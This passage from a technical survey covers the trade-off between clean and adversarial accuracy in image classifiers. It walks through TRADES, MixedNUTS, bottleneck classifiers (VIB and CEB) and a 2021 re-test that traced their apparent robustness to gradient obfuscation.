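No classifier can maximise both clean and robust accuracy. In clean data, x₁ disagrees with the weak features about 5% of the time, and the weak features are then right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these cases. The attack makes the same kind of disagreement occur 95% of the time, but now x₁ is right. The classifier still follows x₁ at most a fifth of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, a clean error of δ limits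 robust accuracy to 19δ. Robust accuracy can therefore reach at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and at most 95% when clean accuracy is 95%.

More training data cannot help, because the conflict lies in the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this kind of task a standard linear classifier learns to rely on the weak features, whereas an adversarially trained one uses only x₁. They found similar behaviour in linear classifiers that separate the MNIST digits 5 and 7. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold.

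*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* gives a plausible mechanism for the loss. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists it among the main explanations, alongside later work by Ilyas and colleagues on predictive but fragile features. Neither the constructed task nor the digit experiment establishes how much of the loss on photographs is unavoidable.

### Are image classes too close together?

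Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that none of the loss in clean accuracy is inherent to robustness. If two classes are more than 2ε apart, no image can be within ε of both, so a classifier could in principle be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports the smallest l-infinity distance between training images of different classes. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, so any two such images differ by at least 54 levels in some colour value. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move each image by only 8 levels, too little to make the two identical. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.180 on a version of ImageNet with broader classes, after a few duplicates and noisy pictures were removed from the latter. Both distances are more than twice the usual budgets.

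If the CIFAR-10 measurement holds for all images, a robust classifier exists. It assigns each image to the class with the closest member, counting every possible image of that class, not just those in the dataset. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from any other. After a change of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others, so the label stays the same. This argument does not apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap.

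The argument has two weaknesses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, and classes that are far apart in a sample may still touch elsewhere. The classifier in the proof also requires every possible member of each class. With only 50,000 examples, a new picture of a cat may be as far from the nearest cat example as from the nearest dog example, in which case the distance between classes does not help to label it. So the proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier may exist, but not that anyone can train one.

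Yang and colleagues then looked at where training falls short in practice. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with 10-step PGD at a perturbation size of 0.031. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting.

| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | PGD, training images | PGD, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
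| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| TRADES, weight 6, with dropout | 96.60% | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

The adversarially trained network is both accurate and robust on its training images, and most of the loss appears on new images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

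A large network could also reach high training accuracy by memorising a finite sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, so high training accuracy does not settle the dispute. The results with synthetic images are stronger evidence, because the robust WideResNet-70-16 gained 8 points of clean accuracy while its lowest known robust accuracy also rose, from 57.14% to 70.69%. Much of the loss at 8/255 therefore seems to come from too little data, though a smaller unavoidable part may remain.

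### Deriving the TRADES loss

For a fixed amount of data, TRADES lets the user choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can alter so that it gets them wrong. The main TRADES network has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08% under AutoAttack, so its natural error is 15.08% and its boundary error is 31.84%. The 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%.

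Training needs gradients, and both errors only count right and wrong answers. Suppose there are two classes, y is +1 or −1, and the network predicts the sign of a score f(x). Zhang and colleagues replace each error with a smooth upper bound:

1. For the natural error they use φ(f(x)·y), where φ is a loss that falls as its input grows, such as the logistic loss with φ(0) scaled to 1.
2. An image adds to the boundary error only if some permitted x′ has a score of the opposite sign, or zero, so that f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. Then φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive λ. The maximum of this quantity over x′, averaged over all images, can therefore never be less than the boundary error.

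Adding the two gives

minimise E[ φ(f(x)·y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ].

The full theorem transforms the first term further, but Zhang and colleagues drop this step and let λ make up for it. For many classes, the usual form, as given in *SORA*, is

minimise E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) ],

where f(x) now stands for the predicted probabilities, L is the cross-entropy loss and β is 1/λ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p·log(p/q), measures how far the prediction under attack has moved from the clean one. The attack starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the image itself the divergence is at its minimum and has no gradient to follow. The second term does not use the label, so it can also train on unlabelled images.

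A two-class example shows what β does. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. Network B gives it 0.7 and 0.6.

| Network | Clean loss | Divergence | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| B | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

At β = 1 the loss favours the more confident network A, and at β = 6 it favours the more stable network B. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested it with 20-step PGD at 0.031:

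| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1.0 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

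### Mixing an ordinary and a robust network

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, recover some clean accuracy without further training by combining two existing networks:

mixed probabilities = (1 − α) · ordinary network + α · robust network, with α between ½ and 1

MixedNUTS works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks can be extremely confident in wrong answers under attack, so MixedNUTS ignores their confidence and gives their chosen class a probability of 1.

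The mixture then follows the robust network's prediction only if the robust network gives that class a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than the class predicted by the ordinary network. With α = 0.8, this threshold is 0.25. Suppose the ordinary network gives "cat" a probability of 1, while the robust network gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.4. The mixture predicts "cat", with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the robust network instead gives "dog" 0.7 and "cat" 0.3, the mixture predicts "dog", with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

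MixedNUTS also transforms the robust network's logits to widen the difference between its sure and unsure predictions. The transformation rescales the logits, pushes the low ones towards zero and raises the result to a power. A search over 512 combinations sets its three parameters, along with α, so that the robust network keeps about 98.5% of its correct answers under attack (99% on ImageNet).

Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The robust figures for MixedNUTS use a version of AutoAttack adapted to it, and those for the separate networks use standard AutoAttack, all with the usual l-infinity budgets.

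| Dataset | Robust network | Ordinary network | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 98.50% / 0.00% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 91.38% / 0.00% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 86.18% / 0.00% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

The gain is largest on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by 7.9 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.9 points. Parts of MixedNUTS block gradients, as MeanSparse does, so Bai and colleagues adapted the attack to take gradients from a smooth substitute for the system. A version of the attack that did not bypass the logit transformation overestimated CIFAR-100 robust accuracy by more than a point, at 42.97%. RobustBench still lists 69.71% as the lowest known robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 system.

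Part of the improvement comes from data, since the ordinary networks had been pre-trained on large outside datasets. Bai and colleagues also ran a fairer test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mixing a TRADES network trained with β = 6 and one trained with β = 0, which is equivalent to ordinary training. The mixtures offered better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than single networks trained with β values between 0 and 6. A single TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than the smaller original.

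The drawback is that both networks must run on every image, which adds 25% to the computation on CIFAR-10 and doubles it on ImageNet. Dual-teacher distillation avoids this by training a single network to imitate both an ordinary network and a robust one.

### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent changes to the training itself have brought smaller gains. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that the network classifies correctly but can misclassify after an attack with a tenth of the budget. Weakening the training attack on these images raised clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, so their method, RAAT, uses a smaller budget for these images. RAAT also attacks two augmented versions of each image and blends the results. It trains the network to make its prediction for the blend match the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked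 versions.

Compared with PGD training, RAAT raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 82.92% to 83.69% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. An ordinary ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 93.02% in Bunzel's reference table, about 9 points higher than with RAAT.

The advantage is less clear against stronger baselines. Wang and colleagues also added their method to a more advanced training recipe and compared it with others on a PreActResNet-18:

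| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.27% | 50.75% |
| RAAT with the advanced recipe (2026) | 82.76% | 51.65% |

RAAT beats RPAT on both clean and robust accuracy. Compared with PGD training with weight averaging, it gains 1.8 points of robust accuracy but loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy, which is a good trade-off. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an add-on that adjusts a network's internal values, with higher robust accuracy and a modest drop in clean accuracy.

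*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one network on a mixture of perturbation budgets, including zero. A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way had 94.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 94.78% of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench. Its robust accuracy was 82.62% at 2/255, 69.40% at 4/255 and 48.27% at 8/255. Sampling unaltered images more often raised clean accuracy to 94.56% but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 to 46.63%. These robust accuracies come from a comparison of the method's own settings, so they should not be ranked against the leaderboard's AutoAttack scores. The network is 7 points more accurate on clean images than the 2018 one, and would also be somewhat more robust at 8/255 if its robust accuracy holds up under AutoAttack.

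### The price of a proof

All the robust accuracies given so far are upper bounds. Training a network so that a lower bound can be proved has reduced clean accuracy far more. RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. It scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But its clean accuracy is 44.73%, about half that of the leading adversarially trained network.

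The network has five layers, and its small size may explain part of the difference. The method of proof also restricts what a network can learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, for example, uses networks whose outputs can never change by more than their inputs do. A large enough gap between the top two scores then proves that the label cannot change within the budget. However, the network has to produce that gap without reacting sharply to any small detail.

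## Bottleneck classifiers trained without attacks: the MNIST and CIFAR-10 claims

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers at Google reported that bottleneck classifiers could resist attacks without the extra computation and loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training brings. They first tested the variational information bottleneck (VIB) on MNIST and a few ImageNet pictures. Its successor, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), appeared to beat the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, but researchers who re-tested it in 2021 attributed much of its robustness to gradient obfuscation.

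### Turning the bottleneck into a loss

The IB objective is to minimise −I(Z;Y) + β·I(Z;X). In VIB, the first part of the network, the encoder, maps each image x to a probability distribution p(z|x) over representations. The objective then depends on p(y|z), the true probability of each label given a representation, and p(z), the distribution of representations over all images. Neither can be computed for real images, so Alemi and colleagues approximated both.

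For the label term, they trained a decoder q(y|z) that predicts the label from z. A KL divergence is never negative, so

E[ −log q(y|z) ] = H(Y|Z) + E[ KL( p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z) ) ] ≥ H(Y|Z).

Since I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), it follows that

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[ −log q(y|z) ].

H(Y) depends only on the dataset, so training can ignore it. The remaining term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

For the compression term, they replaced p(z) with a fixed distribution r(z), called the prior:

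E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ] = I(Z;X) + KL( p(z) ‖ r(z) ) ≥ I(Z;X)

Putting the two bounds together gives the VIB loss:

minimise E[ −log q(y|z) + β · KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ]

Apart from the constant H(Y), this loss is an upper bound on the true objective, and training lowers that bound. The bound may still be loose if the decoder or the prior is a poor approximation.

To compute the loss, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of z. The program then draws noise ε from a standard normal distribution and sets z = μ + σ·ε. Because the noise does not depend on the weights, gradients can pass through μ and σ as usual. With a standard normal prior, the penalty for each dimension is

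½(μ² + σ² − 1) − ln σ.

For μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 2.32 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about 3.3 bits. It is zero only at μ = 0 and σ = 1, where z is pure noise. The penalty therefore pushes every image towards the same noise distribution, and the cross-entropy term has to keep the classes separate.

### VIB on MNIST and ImageNet

For MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used an encoder with two layers of 1,024 units, a 256-dimensional representation z, and a single linear layer as the decoder. At test time they averaged the predictions from 12 random draws of z.

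With β = 0.001, the network misclassified 1.13% of unaltered test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came when the penalty was between 10 and 100 bits. The error rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01, because z carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits.

The paper reports two attacks on the first 1,000 test images. Under FGSM, the ordinary network's accuracy was about 5% at ε = 0.35 and 1% at ε = 0.5. VIB did better, and its advantage grew with β. But the paper gives VIB's accuracy as a multiple of the ordinary network's, which makes gains look large when the baseline is so low, since ten times 1% is only 10%.

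The other attack, from Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest l2 perturbation that changes the label. It fooled the ordinary network on every image, whereas VIB networks kept some accuracy over a wide range of β. This result is hard to interpret as robustness. The attack does not limit the size of the perturbation, so an adversarial example always exists, and a failed attack means only that the search did not find one within its iteration limit.

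VIB networks resisted the Carlini–Wagner attack surprisingly well even as β approached zero, when there is almost no compression, which counts against compression as the explanation. Alemi and colleagues attributed the resistance to the classifier's approximately quadratic shape. They also found no noticeable difference when they switched off the noise at test time, so the resistance did not come from random variation in z masking the perturbations.

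In the much smaller ImageNet test, the team trained a VIB classifier on features from an existing network, Inception ResNet V2. With β = 0.01, it reached 80.12% clean accuracy while keeping only about 45 bits per image. The same classifier without the bottleneck reached 78.75%, and the original network 80.4%.

They then attacked 30 images that each network had classified correctly, trying to make it label them "soccer ball". The attack always succeeded against the two ordinary networks, but against VIB it reached the target on only 17 of the 30 images. It also needed larger changes to the images against VIB, with an average l2 length of 43.3, compared with 14.4 for the original network and 6.5 for the classifier without the bottleneck. However, the attack changed VIB's label on all 30 images, so VIB's robust accuracy was zero.

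### A separate prior for each class

The IB objective has an awkward feature, which is that it rewards and penalises some of the same information. Whatever z reveals about the label is also information about the image, because the label depends on the image. The information about the image splits into two parts:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)

The last term is the residual information, meaning what z reveals about the image beyond its label. CEB penalises only this part. Fischer and Alemi write the objective, with the sign changed to match the one above, as

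minimise −I(Z;Y) + e^(−ρ) · I(Z;X|Y).

This is the same objective as before, rescaled, with β = 1/(1 + e^ρ). A large ρ means little compression. For example, β is 0.007 at ρ = 5 and 0.5 at ρ = 0. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, calls the ideal case the "minimum necessary information", where z carries all the available information about the label and no residual information.

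The difference between VIB and CEB lies in the approximation. CEB gives each class y its own prior r(z|y), and the loss becomes

minimise E[ −log q(y|z) + e^(−ρ) · KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z|y) ) ].

Fischer and Alemi designed CEB to be easy to add to an existing classifier:

1. Remove the network's final layer and treat the remaining output f(x) as the mean of z.
2. During training, add standard normal noise to every value, so that z = f(x) + ε.
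3. Put a linear classifier on top of z.
4. Learn a mean μ_y for each class, and use a normal distribution with that mean and a standard deviation of 1 as the class prior.
5. At test time, leave out the noise and classify f(x) directly.

With these choices, the divergence is half the squared distance between the network's output and the mean of the correct class, ½‖f(x) − μ_y‖². Suppose z has two dimensions and the class means are (3, 0) for "cat" and (−3, 0) for "truck". If a picture of a cat gives f(x) = (2.5, 0.5), its penalty is

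½ · (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits.

This adds 0.092 to the loss at ρ = 1 and only 0.0017 at ρ = 5. The table compares the penalties for several possible encodings of the cat picture, before multiplying by e^(−ρ) or β. The VIB column uses the same noise and a standard normal prior.

| Output f(x) for a cat | CEB penalty (nats) | VIB penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 4.5 |
| (2.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 3.25 |
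| (0, 0) | 4.5 | 0 |
| (−2, 1) | 13 | 2.5 |

VIB's penalty is lowest when every image is encoded at the origin, which would make cats and trucks indistinguishable. For a cat image, CEB's penalty is lowest at the mean of the cat class. CEB also doesn't penalize the distance between class means, so the logits can become so large that PGD has no usable gradient.

### Is the CEB bound tighter?

Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as a tighter approximation to the IB objective than VIB, and the example shows why this can be true. Suppose the two classes are equally common and every image lands exactly on its class mean. The representation then carries information only about the label, so I(Z;X) is at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. VIB's bound is 4.5 nats, more than six times that limit. CEB's bound on the residual information is zero, which is its true value.

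But this advantage comes from VIB using a single normal distribution as its prior. With an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each class mean, VIB's bound would be exact too. Geiger and Fischer (2020), in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, proved that neither bound is tighter in general, giving one example where VIB's is tighter and another where CEB's is. One bound is guaranteed to be tighter only under extra restrictions on the priors and classifiers. They concluded that a tighter approximation does not explain CEB's better results, although Fischer had helped to make the original claim.

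In discussing Fischer's work, *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) suggests that CEB may do better than VIB because it does not force the representations to fit a standard normal distribution. But when Fischer compared the two methods on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, he used a much more flexible VIB prior, a learned mixture of 240 normal distributions. He trained 60 networks, four for each of seven values of ρ with each method and four ordinary ones. CEB had higher clean accuracy than VIB at every value of ρ. It also resisted PGD better under both the l2 and l-infinity norms, although these attacks were designed only to turn each image into the class "trouser", which is easier to resist than an attack that may aim for any wrong label.

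At each ρ, the CEB and VIB networks carried almost the same measured amount of information about the image, so the amount of compression can't explain why their accuracy under attack differed. Within each method, though, networks that compressed more were more accurate under attack. When Fischer replaced the training labels with random ones, ordinary networks eventually memorised them, while CEB and VIB networks with ρ below 6 never did. This is good evidence that the penalty limits memorisation, but the experiment didn't test resistance to attack.

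### The first CIFAR-10 comparison

Fischer also trained a WideResNet-62-7 with a variant of CEB on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 97.51% at ρ = 0 and 97.06% at ρ = 5. Under 7-step PGD, the network with ρ = 0 scored higher than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at every l2 budget and at every l-infinity budget except those between 2/255 and 7/255.

The CEB network oddly fell behind at moderate budgets and then moved ahead at larger ones. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy under a good attack should keep falling. The CEB network may really have lost accuracy more slowly, or the attack may not have used the larger budget well.

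Fischer checked for misleading gradients with a transfer test. He made adversarial examples on the ρ = 5 network and on the adversarially trained one, then tried them on the ρ = 0 network. They were less effective than examples made on the ρ = 0 network itself, and he took this as evidence against gradient masking, a form of gradient obfuscation. Successful transfer attacks would have exposed a problem, but their failure is only weak evidence that there was none. The ρ = 5 network could have had misleading gradients of its own, and examples from the adversarially trained network might transfer poorly because the two networks were so different.

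### The main CIFAR-10 study

Fischer and Alemi then ran a larger study using the WideResNet-28-10. They trained 25 CEB networks, with ρ running from −1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and an ordinary network for comparison. Three details of the training matter for the results:

- They removed all batch normalisation, because networks that had it were much less robust to l-infinity attacks.
- They used AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image changes such as shifts in brightness and contrast.
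- They trained for 1,500 passes through the data, since AutoAugment requires long training.

Only the 17 networks with ρ of at least 1 trained successfully. The other eight fell to chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the team began training with the bottleneck almost off, at ρ = 100, and tightened it gradually. Fischer and Alemi attribute these failures to insufficient network capacity, and the larger WideResNet-62-7 had trained at ρ = 0. The failures limit the method because robustness appeared to improve as ρ fell.

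The l-infinity test was PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. Fischer and Alemi chose an l2 attack that was about equally difficult for the adversarially trained network. The results were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, l-infinity | PGD, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEB, no batch normalisation | 93.9% to 95.1% | many above 46% | above 80% |
| Ordinary, no batch normalisation | 94.4% | 8% | 66% |
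| Ordinary, with batch normalisation | 97.3% | 0% | 73% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | about 46% | 45.7% |

Many of the CEB networks beat the adversarially trained network even on the kind of attack it was trained against, and their accuracy on unaltered images was about 7 percentage points higher. When the team varied the attack budget for four of the CEB networks, those with ρ of 4 or less stayed ahead at most budgets. If these scores had held up, bottleneck training would have been the better defence on every measure in the table.

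There was already reason for caution, because CEB networks that kept batch normalisation rarely scored above 10% under the l-infinity attack. If compression itself provided the robustness, it is not obvious why batch normalisation would remove nearly all of it. A change in how easily PGD can follow the gradients would explain the drop more naturally.

The attack was also limited. Each step was four-thirds of the budget divided by the number of steps, or about 0.53 levels out of 255. Twenty steps could move a pixel value by at most 10.7 levels, while the permitted range is 16 levels wide. Fischer and Alemi report no restarts. They describe the attacks as targeted in the text but as untargeted in a figure caption and the list of findings. Untargeted attacks are a harder test for the defence.

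The comparison scores came from Mądry and colleagues, so the two kinds of network may not have faced identical attacks. The CEB networks were also trained with AutoAugment, whereas Mądry and colleagues used only random crops and flips. The difference in augmentation probably explains some of the gap in clean accuracy.

Fischer and Alemi concluded from the l2 column that adversarial training had failed to generalise to a new kind of attack, because even the ordinary networks did better. The concern is legitimate, but if an undefended network keeps 66% or 73% accuracy under a supposedly strong attack, there is reason to doubt the attack. PGD with an l2 budget had already given Mądry and colleagues misleading results on MNIST.

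### ImageNet and common corruptions

The ImageNet experiments compared CEB with ordinary training on six versions of ResNet. Fischer and Alemi trained ten CEB networks for each version, with ρ from 1 to 10, and reported the one with the best clean accuracy.

They tested these networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five strengths. The corruptions are the same for every network, so nobody searches for the most damaging one. The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network that scores 100. Lower scores are better.

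They also ran l-infinity PGD with ten steps and a budget of 16/255, trying to push each image into a randomly chosen wrong class. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for CEB:

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE | Accuracy under targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no AutoAugment | 76.0% / 77.2% | 77.0 / 72.0 | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.5% / 78.1% | 64.4 / 62.1 | 0.6% / 2.7% |
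| ResNet-50, double width | 78.2% / 79.8% | 62.0 / 57.8 | 0.6% / 6.8% |
| ResNet-152, no AutoAugment | 77.6% / 78.4% | 71.9 / 65.7 | 0.6% / 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.3% / 80.1% | 57.4 / 55.0 | 0.6% / 16.2% |
| ResNet-152, double width | 79.3% / 80.7% | 57.8 / 53.2 | 0.7% / 20.7% |

The corruption results are the strongest evidence in favour of CEB. CEB networks made fewer errors than matching ordinary networks in 89 of 90 comparisons, and the exception was a difference of 0.1 points. Misleading gradients cannot inflate these scores, because the corruptions are made without gradients. Comparing the best of ten CEB networks with a single ordinary one gave CEB some advantage, but that seems unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. CEB therefore appears to make networks less sensitive to ordinary damage to an image.

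The attack results are less reliable. Fischer and Alemi used 20 attack steps in the study's February 2020 preprint and ten in the later version. The CEB version of ResNet-50 without AutoAugment scored 0.6% with 20 steps and 9.0% with ten. Its clean accuracy was the same in both versions of the study, so it was apparently the same network. The double-width ResNet-50 scored 0.5% with 20 steps and 6.8% with ten, but the ResNet-152 networks kept 15% to 20% accuracy with 20 steps.

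Strong bottlenecks also hurt training and accuracy on ImageNet. Every ResNet-50 with ρ = 0 failed to train. ResNet-152 trained only after the researchers changed other settings, and its clean accuracy was then around 72%, well below the ordinary network's.

### The appeal of training without attacks

Fischer and Alemi mainly concluded from the l2 comparison that a defence should not depend on knowing the attack in advance, as adversarial training does. The corruption results modestly support the idea that a bottleneck can work without that knowledge. CEB improved performance on many kinds of corruption, although some of the networks were trained with AutoAugment, which applies some similar changes to the training images.

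Fischer and Alemi also claim that CEB does not reduce clean accuracy. They cite an adversarially trained ImageNet network with 62.32% clean accuracy, compared with 78.81% for the same network after ordinary training. CEB raised clean accuracy on all six ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, whether the claim holds depends on the baseline. CEB matched the ordinary network without batch normalisation, but the best CEB network was 2.2 points less accurate than the ordinary network with it. Removing batch normalisation was part of the defence, so this difference counts as accuracy lost to the defence. The loss is much smaller than the drop of about 8 points that Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training.

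Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025), in *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, trained VIB and CEB classifiers on features from an existing network, with five runs for each setting. Both methods mostly lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet as well, but improved resistance to FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They left PGD and AutoAttack for future work, so these results do not show whether the networks would resist stronger attacks.

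Training a bottleneck classifier does take less computation than adversarial training. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the representation in Fischer and Alemi's code has 2,048 values, so the class means add about 2 million weights for 1,000 classes. These weights add at most about 2 million multiplications per image to a forward pass of roughly 4 billion, or 0.05%. There is no extra computation at test time, because the network needs neither the noise nor the class means. The small MNIST network of Alemi and colleagues needs about 12% more computation, because the encoder has to output standard deviations as well as means. Ten-step PGD multiplies the computation per training step by 7.7, and a one-step attack multiplies it by 1.7.

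Those figures are for a single training step, and total computation also depends on the number of steps. The CIFAR-10 networks in the CEB study were trained for 1,500 passes through the data. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD for 100 passes, the length Pan and Yao used in their benchmark, takes about as much computation as 770 ordinary passes for a network of the same size. The published CEB recipe would therefore take about twice as much computation, although most of that comes from the long training schedule for AutoAugment, not from the bottleneck.

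## The 2021 re-test of bottleneck classifiers under stronger attacks

In 2021 Korshunova and colleagues trained new VIB and CEB networks and tested them with much stronger attacks than those used in the original papers. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared. They concluded that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence and that gradient obfuscation had probably inflated the earlier results. One of the five researchers, Alexander Alemi, had co-written both the VIB and CEB papers.

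### Gradient obfuscation and its warning signs

A defence obfuscates its gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, so a different attack can still find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the network contains an operation with no usable slope, such as rounding, or because of numerical error.
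- Stochastic gradients change from one pass to the next because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control in very deep computations.

In "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security", Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

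Bottleneck networks can have the first two problems. A VIB network that samples its representation is random, and the logits of a CEB network can grow so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
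- An attacker without access to the gradients does better than one who has them.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, added more checks, such as doubling the number of attack steps to see whether accuracy still falls. They warned that a completely ineffective defence could pass all of them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also objects to checklists, arguing that obfuscation is a matter of degree and that yes-or-no questions cannot be used to compare networks.

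Adversarially trained networks often do well on these checks. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), for example, attacks without access to the network were weaker than attacks with it, the loss surface was smooth, and the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was about the same as under a single gradient-based attack.

### MNIST: a grey square and many restarts

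For MNIST, Korshunova and colleagues copied the VIB design of Alemi and colleagues and trained ten networks for each value of β. Clean accuracy was between 98.2% and 98.9%. Under FGSM, the VIB networks again did much better than undefended ones, but the best β was 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the original study. Switching off the noise at test time also changed the results, an effect the original study had not found.

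The first sign that FGSM was too weak was that some VIB networks scored well above 10% against it at ε = 0.5. At this budget, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, which limits any network to about 10% accuracy. FGSM had therefore missed adversarial examples that certainly existed.

FGSM is a crude attack, so its failure at such a large budget is weak evidence by itself. Korshunova and colleagues then got stronger evidence by running PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.2 and increasing the number of restarts. Forty steps are enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. With enough restarts, the accuracy of the VIB networks fell to zero. At ε = 0.1, restarts could reduce their accuracy below that of the undefended network.

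Simple arithmetic shows how a single run can mislead. Suppose every image has an adversarial example, but each run of the attack has only a 10% chance of finding it. The share of images that survive n independent runs is 0.9ⁿ:

| Runs | Measured robust accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0% |

By contrast, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 2.5 points of accuracy when the number of attack runs rose from 1 to 20, at the larger budget of 0.3.

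### CIFAR-10: undefended networks that looked robust

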